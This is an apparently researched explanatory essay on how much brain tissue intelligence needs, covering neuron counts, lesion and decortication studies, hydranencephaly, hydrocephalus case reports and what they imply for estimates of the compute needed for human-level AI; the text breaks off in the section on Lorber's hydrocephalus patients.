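# How Much of the Human Brain Is Needed for Intelligence

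## The parts of the brain and what "needed" can mean

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms. It regulates the body, controls movement and makes perception, memory, language and reasoning possible. Its regions contribute unequally to these functions. Some people converse and hold jobs with one cerebral hemisphere missing, while damage to a few cubic centimetres just above the spinal cord often kills. Neurologists have used such cases since the nineteenth century to work out what each region does. The cases also interest people who estimate how much computing hardware human-level thinking requires, because those estimates often start from the size of the whole brain.

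### The main regions

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the two hemispheres, a few millimetres thick. Most perception, language and reasoning depend on it. Anatomists divide each hemisphere into four lobes: frontal behind the forehead, temporal beside the ear, parietal towards the top and occipital at the back. The cortex consists of grey matter, which is dense with the bodies of neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals. The white matter beneath it is mostly long fibres that link distant neurons. The largest bundle of these fibres, the corpus callosum, joins the left hemisphere to the right.

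Several smaller structures sit deeper. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped masses near the centre, relays nearly all sensory signals to the cortex and also carries signals between cortical areas. The nearby basal ganglia help select and start movements. The hypothalamus lies just below the thalamus and weighs only a few grams. Much of the brain's role in homeostasis (keeping bodily quantities such as temperature, blood pressure and energy stores within limits) depends on it. The brainstem, the stalk joining the brain to the spinal cord, controls breathing, heart rate and wakefulness. The cerebellum, behind the brainstem and under the back of the hemispheres, is best known for coordinating movement.

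For decades, textbooks said the brain had 100 billion neurons, usually without a reference. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, recalls an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists in which most believed the figure but none could name its original source. The count that replaced it came from Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*. They cut up the brains of four men who had died aged 50 to 71 without neurological disease, and ground each region in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained, floating in liquid. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, counted a small sample under a microscope and scaled up. To distinguish neurons from other cells, they used an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. Processing one brain took four to six weeks.

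| Region | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex with its white matter | 1,233 g | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% | 13 million |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69.0 billion | 80% | 450 million |
| Thalamus, hypothalamus, basal ganglia and upper brainstem | 118 g | 8% | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 6 million |
| Whole brain, without the lowest part of the brainstem | 1,509 g | 100% | 86.1 billion | 100% | 57 million |

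The final column, which is simple division, shows why the regions rank differently by mass than by number of neurons. Cortex and white matter make up most of the brain's mass, but the cerebellum has most of the neurons because it is packed with granule cells, which are among the smallest neurons in the body. A percentage of "the brain" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is given. Removing one cerebral hemisphere and leaving the cerebellum alone would take out about 40% of the brain's mass but under 10% of its neurons. A person born without a cerebellum lacks a tenth of the usual mass and four-fifths of the usual neurons.

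Neuron count is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. A granule cell receives only about four inputs, while a typical cortical neuron receives thousands. The cortex and its white matter again rank first in non-neuronal cells, with 72% of the total.

The thalamus has only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons, but nearly all signals on their way to the cortex pass through it. *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions* (Wegiel, Flory and colleagues, 2014) counted about 49 million thalamic neurons per hemisphere in its comparison group, people without autism, or roughly 100 million for both sides.

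People use all of their brains, and none of this supports the popular belief that they use only 10%. Herculano-Houzel suspects that the belief grew out of an old textbook claim that neurons make up a tenth of brain cells, when they actually make up about half.

### How firm the counts are

In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely criticised the small sample of four brains. He worked backwards from the published mean, spread and range to the four individual totals, which were 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion neurons. Their standard deviation is 8.1 billion, so the standard error of the mean is 8.1/√4, or about 4 billion. For a sample this small, the 95% margin is 3.18 times that, or about 13 billion, so the average for men could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A related group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and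 found an average of only 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch, and Goriely found no good explanation for the difference. Age, sex, brain weight and differences in dissection are all candidates.

Roberto Lent, who worked on both counts, replied the next year in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He defends the method, stresses how hard post-mortem work on human brains is, and recommends caution in using the number. His reply is fair, but defending the method does not change the statistical limits of a sample of four brains.

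The rival technique, stereology, gives higher totals. Researchers slice the brain and count cells in a systematic sample of small known volumes. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports averages of 23 billion neurons in the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cerebral cortex, for men and 19 billion for women, from 94 Danish brains. For the cerebellum, it reports 109 billion granule cells, from 19 men. The figures for men add up to about 130 billion, 50% more than the usual total.

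Even in that sum, the cerebellum holds a little over 80% of the neurons and the cortex a little under 20%. The disagreement over the total therefore barely changes the shares in the table, which matter most for interpreting cases of missing tissue. The deep structures are the only part the table is known to undercount. Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and their antibody does not stain certain brainstem neurons. Even if the true figure were double, the deep structures would hold less than 2% of the neurons.

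Neocortical neuron counts in the Danish series also varied more than twofold, from 14.7 to 32 billion, among adults whom the researchers classed as normal. Some of that spread must be measurement error, and nobody had tested these people's intelligence. Still, a person at the top of the range could lose half of their neocortical neurons and have about as many left as a person at the bottom.

### Missing volume and missing neurons

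Most people with large brain defects in the medical literature were examined while alive, so the evidence comes from scans, which show the brain's shape and volume but not its cells. In *Microstructural alterations of human medial temporal lobe in dementia*, Castro-Fonseca, Meireles and colleagues (2026) say that matching scan measurements to absolute cell numbers is impossible in living people, so they scanned hemispheres from dead donors, then broke down the tissue and counted the cells.

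The number of neurons lost when brain tissue is missing depends heavily on where the tissue is missing. A gram of cerebellum holds more than thirty times as many neurons as a gram of cortex with its white matter. The white matter of the hemispheres makes up roughly 40% of the brain's mass, so a large hole there can remove many connections but few neuron bodies.

A single brain structure can also shrink without losing neurons. Wegiel and colleagues soaked brain tissue in alcohol before slicing it, which removed water and shrank the thalamus from about 5.5 to 3.0 cubic centimetres per hemisphere but left its neurons in place. Ageing has a milder effect on living tissue. Walløe and colleagues report that the cerebellum loses 16% of its volume over adult life with no overall loss of neurons, although the front lobe loses about 40% of its neurons.

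Disease can make the volume of a brain region either understate or overstate its shortage of neurons. *Striking reduction in neurons and glial cells in anterior thalamic nuclei*, a study of older women with Down syndrome, found one part of the thalamus 62% smaller than in women of the same age, with almost 70% fewer neurons. An earlier count in the same brains had found a neighbouring part 59% smaller, but with only 43% fewer neurons. Someone looking at the volumes alone would have guessed that the two parts were about equally affected.

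The weight of a whole brain does not reliably indicate how many neurons it has either. Among the five women in the data that Goriely analysed, the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a rule, but they are reason to be cautious about estimating a particular patient's neuron count from brain weight.

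A scan can understate how much of the brain is still working, especially in hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain that stretches and compresses the surrounding tissue. A hemisphere can look almost empty while an unknown share of its neurons survives in a thin layer against the skull. A scan can also overstate how much tissue is in use. In many operations for severe epilepsy, surgeons cut a hemisphere's connections but leave it in the head. The scan then shows plenty of tissue on that side, but none of it contributes to the patient's thinking.

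### What an IQ score measures

Studies of people with missing brain tissue usually report intelligence as an IQ score. In IQ tests, people define words, repeat strings of digits, find the rule in a series of shapes or copy a pattern with blocks. Publishers give each test to a large sample in every age group and scale the results so that the population mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. About two in three people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in fifty scores below 70, the approximate cutoff clinicians have long used for intellectual disability. Older reports often split the score into verbal IQ, for tasks done in words, and performance IQ, for visual and spatial tasks.

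An IQ score is a position in a ranking, so a score of 50 does not mean half the intelligence of 100. A person with an IQ of 70 after brain surgery is badly impaired by the standards of ordinary life, but many people with that score still talk in sentences, learn new tasks and plan a day. Such a person counts as a success if the question is what tissue human thought requires at all. If the question is whether the missing tissue mattered, the same score is strong evidence that some ability was lost, although the disease that led to the operation may account for part of the loss.

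The tests also miss some abilities. Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient known to researchers as H.M., scored 112 in 1955, two years after a surgeon had removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes. Yet he could form almost no lasting new memories and needed care for the rest of his life. The tests barely measure social judgement, initiative or the ability to manage one's own affairs over weeks either. Conversely, some performance tasks are timed and need two good hands, so a weak arm can lower a patient's score even though it has little to do with reasoning.

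IQ scores in old case reports can mislead for two more reasons. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, so a test with outdated norms gives scores that are too high. Hardly anyone takes an IQ test before an injury, so the size of the drop has to be guessed.

### Four questions in one

"How much of the brain is needed for intelligence?" combines four questions: what keeps a person alive, what an adult needs to keep thinking, what a child needs to become intelligent, and what the smallest possible thinking system would need. These questions have different answers and rely on different evidence.

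Staying alive depends on small, deep structures. According to Live Science's *How much of your brain do you need to survive?*, Cleveland Clinic neurosurgeon William Bingaman has performed more than 500 hemispherectomies, which remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere. He will not disconnect the brainstem, thalamus or basal ganglia. Strokes in the brainstem are usually fatal. But a structure can be essential to thinking simply because it keeps the rest of the system running, as the heart does, so death after brainstem damage is not evidence that reasoning happens there.

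An adult's ability to think after brain damage depends more on where the damage is than on how much tissue is lost, because by adulthood particular functions depend on particular tissue. In most people, language relies on the left hemisphere, and a modest stroke in the wrong part of it can leave an adult unable to speak or follow speech, even with well over 90% of the brain intact.

Children can adapt to brain damage better than adults because of plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections so that remaining tissue takes over a function. Live Science describes a woman known as EG who learned from an unrelated scan that she had no left temporal lobe, probably because of a cyst in early childhood. EG reads normally, has a better-than-average vocabulary and speaks Russian as a second language. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, found that EG's language activity had moved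 to the right side of her brain. Fedorenko says that earlier damage usually leads to a better outcome, except in the cerebellum. Damage there tends to do more harm in children because the cerebellum grows fast in childhood and many other parts of development depend on it.

EG's fluency shows that other tissue can do the work of the left temporal lobe if it starts early enough. It does not show that the lobe is idle in other people, and a single case cannot show how often such takeovers succeed. The tissue that takes over had uses of its own, and researchers call the loss of visual and spatial ability "crowding" when one hemisphere must also support language.

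Surviving patients can lower the upper limit on what the smallest possible intelligent system would need, but they cannot establish the minimum. Someone who reasons well with half the usual cortex shows that half is enough, given a human childhood and a human body, but a tenth might also be enough. A patient who fares badly does not establish a minimum either, because damage removes specific connections along with general capacity and often brings seizures or heavy medication. Similarly, a computer program may crash when someone deletes a tenth of its code, even though a skilled programmer could have written the whole program in half the length. Researchers try to estimate the minimum computing speed that human-level thinking requires, which they express in FLOP/s (floating point operations, meaning additions or multiplications of numbers, per second).

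## How neuroscientists separate thinking from bodily regulation and reflex

Some brain tissue regulates the body, and a machine that only had to think could perhaps do without it. To find out how much, neuroscientists must distinguish homeostatic functions and reflexes from cognitive functions (learning, remembering, reasoning, planning and using language). They compare patients with different injuries, cut animal brains at chosen levels, stimulate brain tissue with electricity and record its activity.

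### The logic of dissociation

Suppose a patient with damage in one area fails a memory test but passes a vocabulary test. Neurologists call this a single dissociation. It suggests that memory depends on the damaged area and vocabulary does not, but the memory test may have been harder. Damage anywhere in the brain tends to impair performance on hard tests before easy ones.

A second patient with damage elsewhere, who passes the memory test and fails the vocabulary test, makes that explanation much less likely. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation. Face recognition is a well-known example. Some people with damage to the underside of the brain, towards the back, cannot recognise faces but can still recognise objects that are just as hard to tell apart. Other patients, some with damage only on the left, can recognise faces but struggle with objects.

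Researchers apply similar reasoning to animal experiments. Macmillan's *2.2 Tools of Discovery and Older Brain Structures*, a psychology textbook chapter, describes rats that eat less and less until they starve after damage to one area of the hypothalamus, and rats that overeat after damage to another. General illness wouldn't explain both results, because it should have reduced appetite in both groups.

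A double dissociation shows that two abilities do not depend on exactly the same tissue. It does not show that either area does its job alone, because the damage may have cut nerve fibres connecting other areas or upset a balance between areas. For example, a cat that has lost the visual cortex on one side ignores objects in half of its visual field. Further damage to the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure that directs the eyes towards objects) on the other side can restore some of the lost behaviour, a recovery called the Sprague effect. This could not happen if the missing cortex were the only tissue able to produce that behaviour.

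### Cutting the brain at successive levels

In animals, researchers can choose where to damage the brain. They disconnect or remove everything above a certain level and observe what the animal can still do. In another animal, they cut higher, leaving more of the brain connected. An ability that survives only the higher cut depends on the tissue between the two levels.

| What the animal keeps | What it can still do |
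|---|---|
| Spinal cord only | Pulls a limb away from a painful pinch; male rodents have erections and ejaculate within minutes of the cut |
| Spinal cord and brainstem ("decerebrate") | Breathes, swallows and stands stiffly; cats walk on a treadmill when a current stimulates the midbrain |
| The same, with hypothalamus and thalamus ("thalamic") | Cats escape punishment but do not mate; rats groom a little and gnaw but never eat on their own |
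| Everything except the cortex ("decorticate") | Rats walk, eat, swim, play, defend themselves, learn simple tasks and mate in part |

Decerebrate animals have reflexes but little that looks like a goal. A decerebrate rat swallows sugar water dripped into its mouth and rejects bitter quinine, but it would starve beside a full bowl. Cutting the brain at different levels can also show quite precisely which part a behaviour depends on. Cats without a cortex hiss, arch their backs and lash their tails at a light touch, and physiologists call this "sham rage" because the cats don't direct it at anything. In 1928 Philip Bard made progressively lower cuts and found that the display disappeared once the back part of the hypothalamus was gone.

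A casual observer of caged rats would not pick out the ones without a cortex, according to *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007), which summarises a 1990 review by the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw. Rats without a cortex stand, climb, hang from bars and sleep in normal postures. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups, though less well than normal females. Cats whose cortex was removed in infancy can learn to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze by sight.

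The rats mostly lose abilities closer to thinking. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, an essay on the same studies, reports that they have difficulty with some complex tasks, cannot reason abstractly about locations and do not hoard food. They can still find their way by landmarks. They also quickly learn to avoid an object that gives shocks, but they do not bury it in sawdust as intact rats do. Whishaw thought clumsiness might explain why they don't bury it.

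A summary can easily overstate these results, for example on mating. Merker writes that decorticate rats of either sex can mate successfully with normal cage mates, but that they omit some components of mating and perform others abnormally. Whishaw and Bryan Kolb studied males in 1985 and concluded that the male's brain could generate the mating movements without a cortex, but that the normal female regulated the approaches, so the male had lost much of the courtship.

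Older experiments support the same conclusion. In 1940 and 1941, Frank Beach found that male rats with more damage to the cortex mated less, although he recorded only the surface area of the damage, so nobody can tell exactly how much cortex each rat lost. Knut Larsson later found that location also mattered, because damage on the sides of the hemispheres impaired mating more than damage near the midline. Rats without a cortex can mate, but this is weak evidence that they can pursue a goal.

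The essay's author is wary of this whole body of work because the results are so far from what prevailing opinion would predict and because neuroscientists now rarely discuss them. It is also odd that removing a rat's entire cortex should do less harm to its reactions to pain than damaging particular cortical areas, which does impair them. Merker's explanation is that a partly damaged cortex may suppress midbrain circuits that would otherwise work well enough, which is known as the Sprague effect.

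The results also do not transfer to people, so they are of little use in estimating how much cortex human reasoning needs. Rats function better than cats after either the decorticate or the thalamic operation, and adult humans who lose most of their cortex on both sides typically end up in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness.

### Stimulating and recording

Results from electrical stimulation are consistent with those from the cuts. According to Merker, currents delivered deep in the midbrain, hypothalamus and thalamus tend to produce whole, natural-looking behaviours such as exploring, eating or defence. Currents above or below that zone more often produce fragments of behaviour. But a current also excites fibres that only pass through the area, so the electrode's position does not prove that the tissue around it organises the behaviour.

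The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurologist Herbert Jasper extended brain stimulation studies to human patients. They drew on 750 operations for epilepsy, done under local anaesthetic so that patients could talk while the surgeon mapped the cortex and then removed parts of it. Merker reports that removing even large pieces never interrupted a patient's consciousness, but that patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information.

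Penfield and Jasper also studied absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and later remembers nothing. Some patients carry on with what they were doing during the lapse, and a few produce automatic speech. Evidently, a well-practised action can continue for a while without the deliberate thought that normally goes with it, even when the action uses the cortex. Stimulating the cortex accidentally set off every other kind of seizure, but never the full electrical pattern of an absence seizure, so Penfield and Jasper inferred that absence seizures started in the upper brainstem. Later researchers have qualified this account but still find that deep brain structures are involved.

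Recording brain activity shows which tissue is active during a task, but not whether the task requires that tissue. It is most useful here for studying patients who cannot move. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 241 people with brain injuries who gave no visible response to commands. Brain scans or scalp electrodes detected a response in 25% of them. These patients understood an instruction and acted on it mentally, although a bedside examination would have suggested they were unaware. A negative result is much weaker evidence about a patient's awareness, because the patient may have been asleep or deaf during the test.

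### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome is the clearest case of thought surviving the loss of almost all voluntary movement. It usually follows a stroke at the front of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. The fibres that carry commands from the cortex to the muscles run through that spot in a tight bundle, so a small lesion paralyses the limbs, face and throat. Most patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down. They communicate by blinking when a helper reciting the alphabet reaches the right letter, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir this way.

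Ordinary intelligence tests rarely work for people who cannot speak or hold a pencil. In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues in Belgium adapted tests of memory, attention, planning and vocabulary so that patients could answer with their eyes, and gave them to ten people with locked-in syndrome. Overall, the patients did about as well as healthy volunteers who also had to answer with their eyes. Deficits appeared mainly in patients who also had damage outside the brainstem. With only ten patients, the study could have missed a small loss of ability, but probably not a large one.

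So an adult who can already think does not need working muscles, or the pathway that controls them, to go on thinking. But thinking still requires the brainstem's arousal system. The stroke destroys the pathway at the front of the brainstem and leaves most of the arousal system, which lies further back, intact. When a stroke extends into that system, the patient falls into a coma.

### Hydranencephaly

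Hydranencephaly is nearly the reverse condition. Most of the cerebral hemispheres die before birth, often because their main arteries have failed, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem and cerebellum usually survive. The condition occurs in an estimated one in 10,000 births. Hydranencephaly differs from hydrocephalus, in which the cortex is compressed but still present, as it was in the rat R222.

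Doctors used to expect infants with hydranencephaly to die within weeks or months. *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly* (McAbee, Chan and Erde, 2000) describes two who lived for 24 and 66 months, and cites reports of survival for up to 19 years. Some long survivors had a flat electroencephalogram (EEG), meaning electrodes on the scalp picked up no brain activity. The circuits that maintain temperature, blood pressure, heartbeat and breathing must therefore work at least partly without the cortex. They often work imperfectly, and trouble regulating body temperature is a common complication.

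Survival does not show what the children experience or understand. Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne (1999), in *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, examined four of them at home and judged all four conscious. *When does consciousness arise?*, a later paper on the subcortical origins of consciousness, summarises the signs as musical preferences, responses to pain and the ability to tell familiar people apart. The title of the 1999 report describes the usual diagnosis, a "developmental vegetative state", as a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Doctors who assume a child is unaware may not look for awareness, and carers who believe them may not provide the stimulation that might bring it out.

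Merker read more than 26,000 messages in an online group for parents and carers, and in 2004 he spent a week with five families at Disney World, where he filmed the children for four hours. They smiled, laughed and cried at appropriate moments and preferred certain toys or tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or pressed switches to start a toy. None of the behavior he describes amounts to conversation or problem-solving.

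The best numbers come from *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014), a survey of 108 caregivers. Between 84 and 95 of them answered each question below.

| Question about the child | Caregivers answering yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Can hear | 93% |
| Knows immediate family | 91% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| Responds to own name | 66% |
| Understands what people say | 38% |
| Anticipates events | 37% |
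| Activates switches on purpose | 31% |
| Makes choices | 27% |
| Has a yes/no response | 15% |
| Uses any words meaningfully | 14% |

Far fewer caregivers reported that their child did anything resembling thought than reported that their child reacted to people. Severe paralysis explains part of this difference, since a child who cannot control an arm will struggle to press a switch. But it does not easily explain why most caregivers thought their child did not understand speech.

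Aleman and Merker argue that parents were not simply exaggerating, because 91% had never seen their child touch or rub a part of the body that hurt and 74% said their child gave no hugs or kisses, although a hopeful parent could easily have said yes. That is a decent argument against wholesale wishful thinking, but the caregivers were volunteers from support groups, nobody checked their answers against an examination, and the survey did not record exactly what tissue each child had left. The 14% who reported meaningful words were only about 13 caregivers, and some of their children may have had working cortex or a different condition. Massive hydrocephalus can look similar, and McAbee and colleagues warn that it may account for some earlier reports of long survival.

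Remnants of cortex complicate every study of hydranencephaly because they might account for some of the children's abilities. Merker's best reply is that the surviving cortex doesn't match what the children can do. Some visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex hardly ever does, yet most of the children hear well and see poorly. Brainstem hearing circuits and damaged optic nerves explain that pattern better than the leftover cortex does. This argument holds for hearing, but the remnants may still help the children recognise a parent or anticipate a routine.

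*Prolonged survival to adulthood of an individual with hydranencephaly* (Bae, Jang and Park, 2008) describes a less hopeful case, a 22-year-old woman whose parents abandoned her as a newborn. She had lived in hospitals and nursing homes ever since. She opened her eyes to sound and pain, but the doctors found no definite awareness and no meaningful action. Her EEG was flat, and only part of her cerebellum remained. Aleman and Merker suggest that a lack of loving care may explain why she differed from children with the condition who live at home. Her extra brain damage could explain it equally well, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

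Merker's conclusion is about consciousness, not intelligence. He defines consciousness to include any experience, and argues that the upper brainstem can produce it by bringing together needs, targets and possible actions. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), a published reply, objects that this definition leaves out self-reflective thought, which nothing the children or the decorticate rats do seems to require. According to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*, Merker accepts that self-awareness and other higher forms of thought may need the cortex. Even if he is right about the brainstem, these children show responsiveness and perhaps feeling, but nothing near ordinary human intelligence.

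### Why thought stops when arousal stops

Neurologists distinguish wakefulness from awareness. *Decoding the circuitry of consciousness* (2019) treats them as two dimensions that usually rise and fall together but can vary independently. A patient in a coma has neither, and their eyes stay closed. A patient in a vegetative state opens and closes their eyes in a rough daily cycle but has no detectable awareness.

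Wakefulness depends heavily on the reticular formation, a network of neurons running up the core of the brainstem. Macmillan's *4.2 Older Brain Structures* describes experiments from 1949 in which Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated this network in a sleeping cat, and the cat became alert almost at once. When Magoun severed the network, the cat fell into a coma and never woke. He had left the nearby sensory pathways intact, so a lack of sensation did not cause the coma.

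The hypothalamus also influences sleep, along with eating, drinking, sex, defence and the response to stress, as Gersema explains in *Neurobiologists help untangle the brain's life-support network*. People with the most typical form of narcolepsy have lost most of a cluster of fewer than 100,000 neurons in the hypothalamus. They fall asleep at the wrong times, but when awake they keep their vocabulary and can still do arithmetic.

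A sleeping brain's cortex still has its neurons and most of its stored knowledge, but it cannot use them normally. During deep sleep, the cortex and thalamus fall into a slow shared rhythm that blocks incoming signals. By releasing chemicals that break up this rhythm and make cortical neurons ready to respond, the arousal systems enable the cortex to process information more than they process it themselves.

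The effects of brain damage support that comparison. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) contrasts injuries to the cortex, which can take away speech or colour perception while the person stays awake, with injuries to lower structures near the midline, which alter the level of consciousness and may leave its contents unchanged. Doctors usually find that damage to the reticular formation causes drowsiness or coma, with every mental ability failing at once. If this structure did the reasoning, we would expect small lesions there to remove particular kinds of reasoning in patients who remained alert. *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine* likewise attributes only a minimal form of awareness to the reticular formation and the neighbouring grey matter of the midbrain, although damage to either can abolish awareness altogether.

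The thalamus is hard to classify as serving either thinking or bodily regulation. Karen Ann Quinlan spent years in a vegetative state after her heart and breathing had stopped. Pathologists who examined her brain after her death found much worse damage in the thalamus than in the cortex. Because she had kept her cycles of waking and sleeping, they suggested that the thalamus matters more for cognition and awareness than for arousal. This is only one complicated case, but it is a good reason not to assume that everything beneath the cortex serves only bodily regulation.

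### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has built a general scheme from this kind of evidence, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* introduces to a wider audience. He divides the brain by how each part gets its abilities. The learning part produces useless signals at first and improves with experience. In his scheme, it makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, the hippocampus (a structure needed to form new memories), the amygdala, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. The steering part, under 10%, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely determine its circuits, which regulate the body, run innate reactions and send the rewards and error signals that train the learning part.

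In his account, each part needs its own senses. A midbrain circuit in mice detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey, and makes the mouse run. Evolution could not have wired that reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. Separate senses would explain why an animal with no visual cortex can still turn towards objects. The account is also consistent with rats without a cortex learning to avoid a shock, because the learning part includes far more than the cortex.

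A recent finding from cell biology fits Byrnes's division well. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) points out that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons. It proposes that the learning part grows by repeating similar modules and the steering part by adding specialised cells. But the variety of cells in a circuit doesn't directly show whether the circuit learns.

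Although the steering part is small, Byrnes thinks that a general intelligence probably needs some of what it provides, including something like curiosity early in training and perhaps an innate pull towards faces and speech. Without these, it might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. He suspects that the curiosity drive could be switched off later, once the system had learned that seeking information is useful. He doubts that social instincts such as guilt and sympathy are necessary, because people who seem to lack many of them can still reason and plan. When a reader asked where the boundary between the two parts lies, Byrnes conceded that assigning a connection between them to either part is a little arbitrary.

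### The case that regulation and thought are intertwined

Several prominent scientists would reject the division, or at least its use to subtract regulation and reflex from the amount of brain needed for intelligence. Peter Sterling argues that the brain regulates the body mainly by prediction. For example, blood pressure rises before a person stands up, and a person looks for water before becoming dehydrated. Prediction requires memory and learning, so on this view regulation involves much of the brain. Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further and treats managing the body's energy as the brain's central job, and thinking as one way of doing it. Luiz Pessoa emphasises that signals run in loops between the cortex and deeper structures, and he holds that emotion and cognition arise from networks that cross the traditional borders. *The global communication pathways of the human brain transcend the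 cortical-subcortical-cerebellar division* (2025) states the anatomical point in its title.

Some people with damage low in the frontal lobes score normally on intelligence tests but make ruinous decisions about money, work and marriage. Antonio Damasio attributes this to the loss of bodily feelings that normally mark an option as good or bad. These cases show that a normal IQ score can miss a serious impairment in decision-making. They also show a dissociation, because the patients can still solve the test problems despite whatever they have lost.

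Another of Damasio's patients counts against one version of the intertwined view. A viral infection had destroyed both of the patient's insulae, the areas of cortex that receive signals about the state of the body and that some theorists thought necessary for a sense of self. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reproduces part of an interview in which the patient jokes about a brain transplant and says, "I am aware that you are aware that I am aware." Conversation like this evidently does not require the insula. The case does not refute Damasio, because he gives the brainstem a large role in feeling.

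Much of the dispute comes from confusing two claims. The first is that thinking depends on bodily regulation and influences it in turn, which nobody seriously denies. Merker gives the example of breathing, which goes unnoticed until oxygen runs short and a feeling of suffocation takes over the mind. The second claim, the only one that would rule out subtraction, is that the same tissue does both jobs, so removing one would necessarily remove the other.

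If the same cortical tissue handles both reasoning and bodily regulation, damage that impairs reasoning should disturb heart rate, hormones and temperature to a similar degree. Survivors of hydranencephaly suggest that it need not, at least for basic regulation. A test in the other direction would replace the body's regulation from outside and see whether reasoning suffers. High spinal injuries come close to such a test. People with these injuries lose most sensation from the body, and some breathe with a machine, yet they can go on working as lawyers or scientists. Their brains developed with normal bodily signals, however, so these cases don't show whether a mind could form without them. Language models have no temperature or blood sugar to keep steady, and they can carry out long chains of reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning in general requires a body to regulate,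 but it doesn't show how much tissue reasoning and regulation share in a human brain.

### What subtraction would save

Excluding the regulatory tissue would reduce the total very little, even if the division were clean. The deep structures, from the basal ganglia down to the upper brainstem, hold only about 0.7 billion neurons, under 1% of the total. Most of these structures do more than regulate the body, so the actual reduction would be even smaller. Measured by volume, removing all of Byrnes's steering part would cut the total by less than a tenth. An estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain would fall to between 0.9 and 0.99 × 10<sup>15</sup>, a change far too small to matter when estimates for human-level thinking differ by factors of a thousand or more.

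If Sterling and Barrett are right that much of the cortex works on behalf of the body, a system with no body could in principle do without that work too, which would make the saving larger. Nobody has measured how much of the cortex's activity serves the body, and on their view it is so intertwined with thinking that it could not simply be removed.

Excluding sensory and motor tissue could lower the neuron count more than excluding the deep structures. If half of the cortex's 16 billion neurons dealt mainly with seeing, hearing, touch and movement, a figure chosen only for illustration, excluding them would remove about 8 billion, more than ten times as many as all the deep structures contain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes guesses, without offering a measurement, that dropping processing irrelevant to a thinking machine, such as smell, would save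 "probably a factor of 2 or something". Excluding the cerebellum would lower the neuron count much more, since it holds four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but this is justified only if thinking can do without it.

The function of sensory tissue is also harder to define than its name suggests. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex responds to Braille and spoken language. It also helps them read, since disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes them misread Braille.

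## Case reports of hydrocephalus with normal or near-normal lives

Most stories about people who live normally with "almost no brain" are about hydrocephalus. Each day the brain makes roughly half a litre of cerebrospinal fluid, which flows through four connected cavities called ventricles and drains into the blood. Hydrocephalus develops when something blocks the flow and the ventricles swell. Surgeons usually treat it with a shunt, a thin tube that drains the excess fluid, typically into the abdomen.

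The best-known story comes from John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield who treated hundreds of children with hydrocephalus. In the 1970s he began to examine them with computed tomography (CT), then a new technique for building cross-sections of the head from X-rays. "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", a 1980 article by Roger Lewin in *Science*, described the results and focused on a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber told Lewin that the student had "virtually no brain", with only "a millimeter or so" of tissue between the ventricles and the outer surface, compared with about 4.5 centimetres in a normal brain.

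Lewin also described about 600 patients whom Lorber had sorted into four groups by ventricle size. In the most severe group, just under a tenth of the total, fluid filled 95% of the skull. Many of these patients were severely disabled, but half had IQs above 100. Newspapers still repeat the claim, usually as 30 people out of 60, as in Reville's Irish Times article *Maybe our brains aren't so important after all*.

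### What Lorber published

Critics often say that Lorber never published his observations. The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) wrote in *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited* that he never put them in a scientific journal. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, could find nothing from Lorber or his associates on the dataset after Lewin's article.

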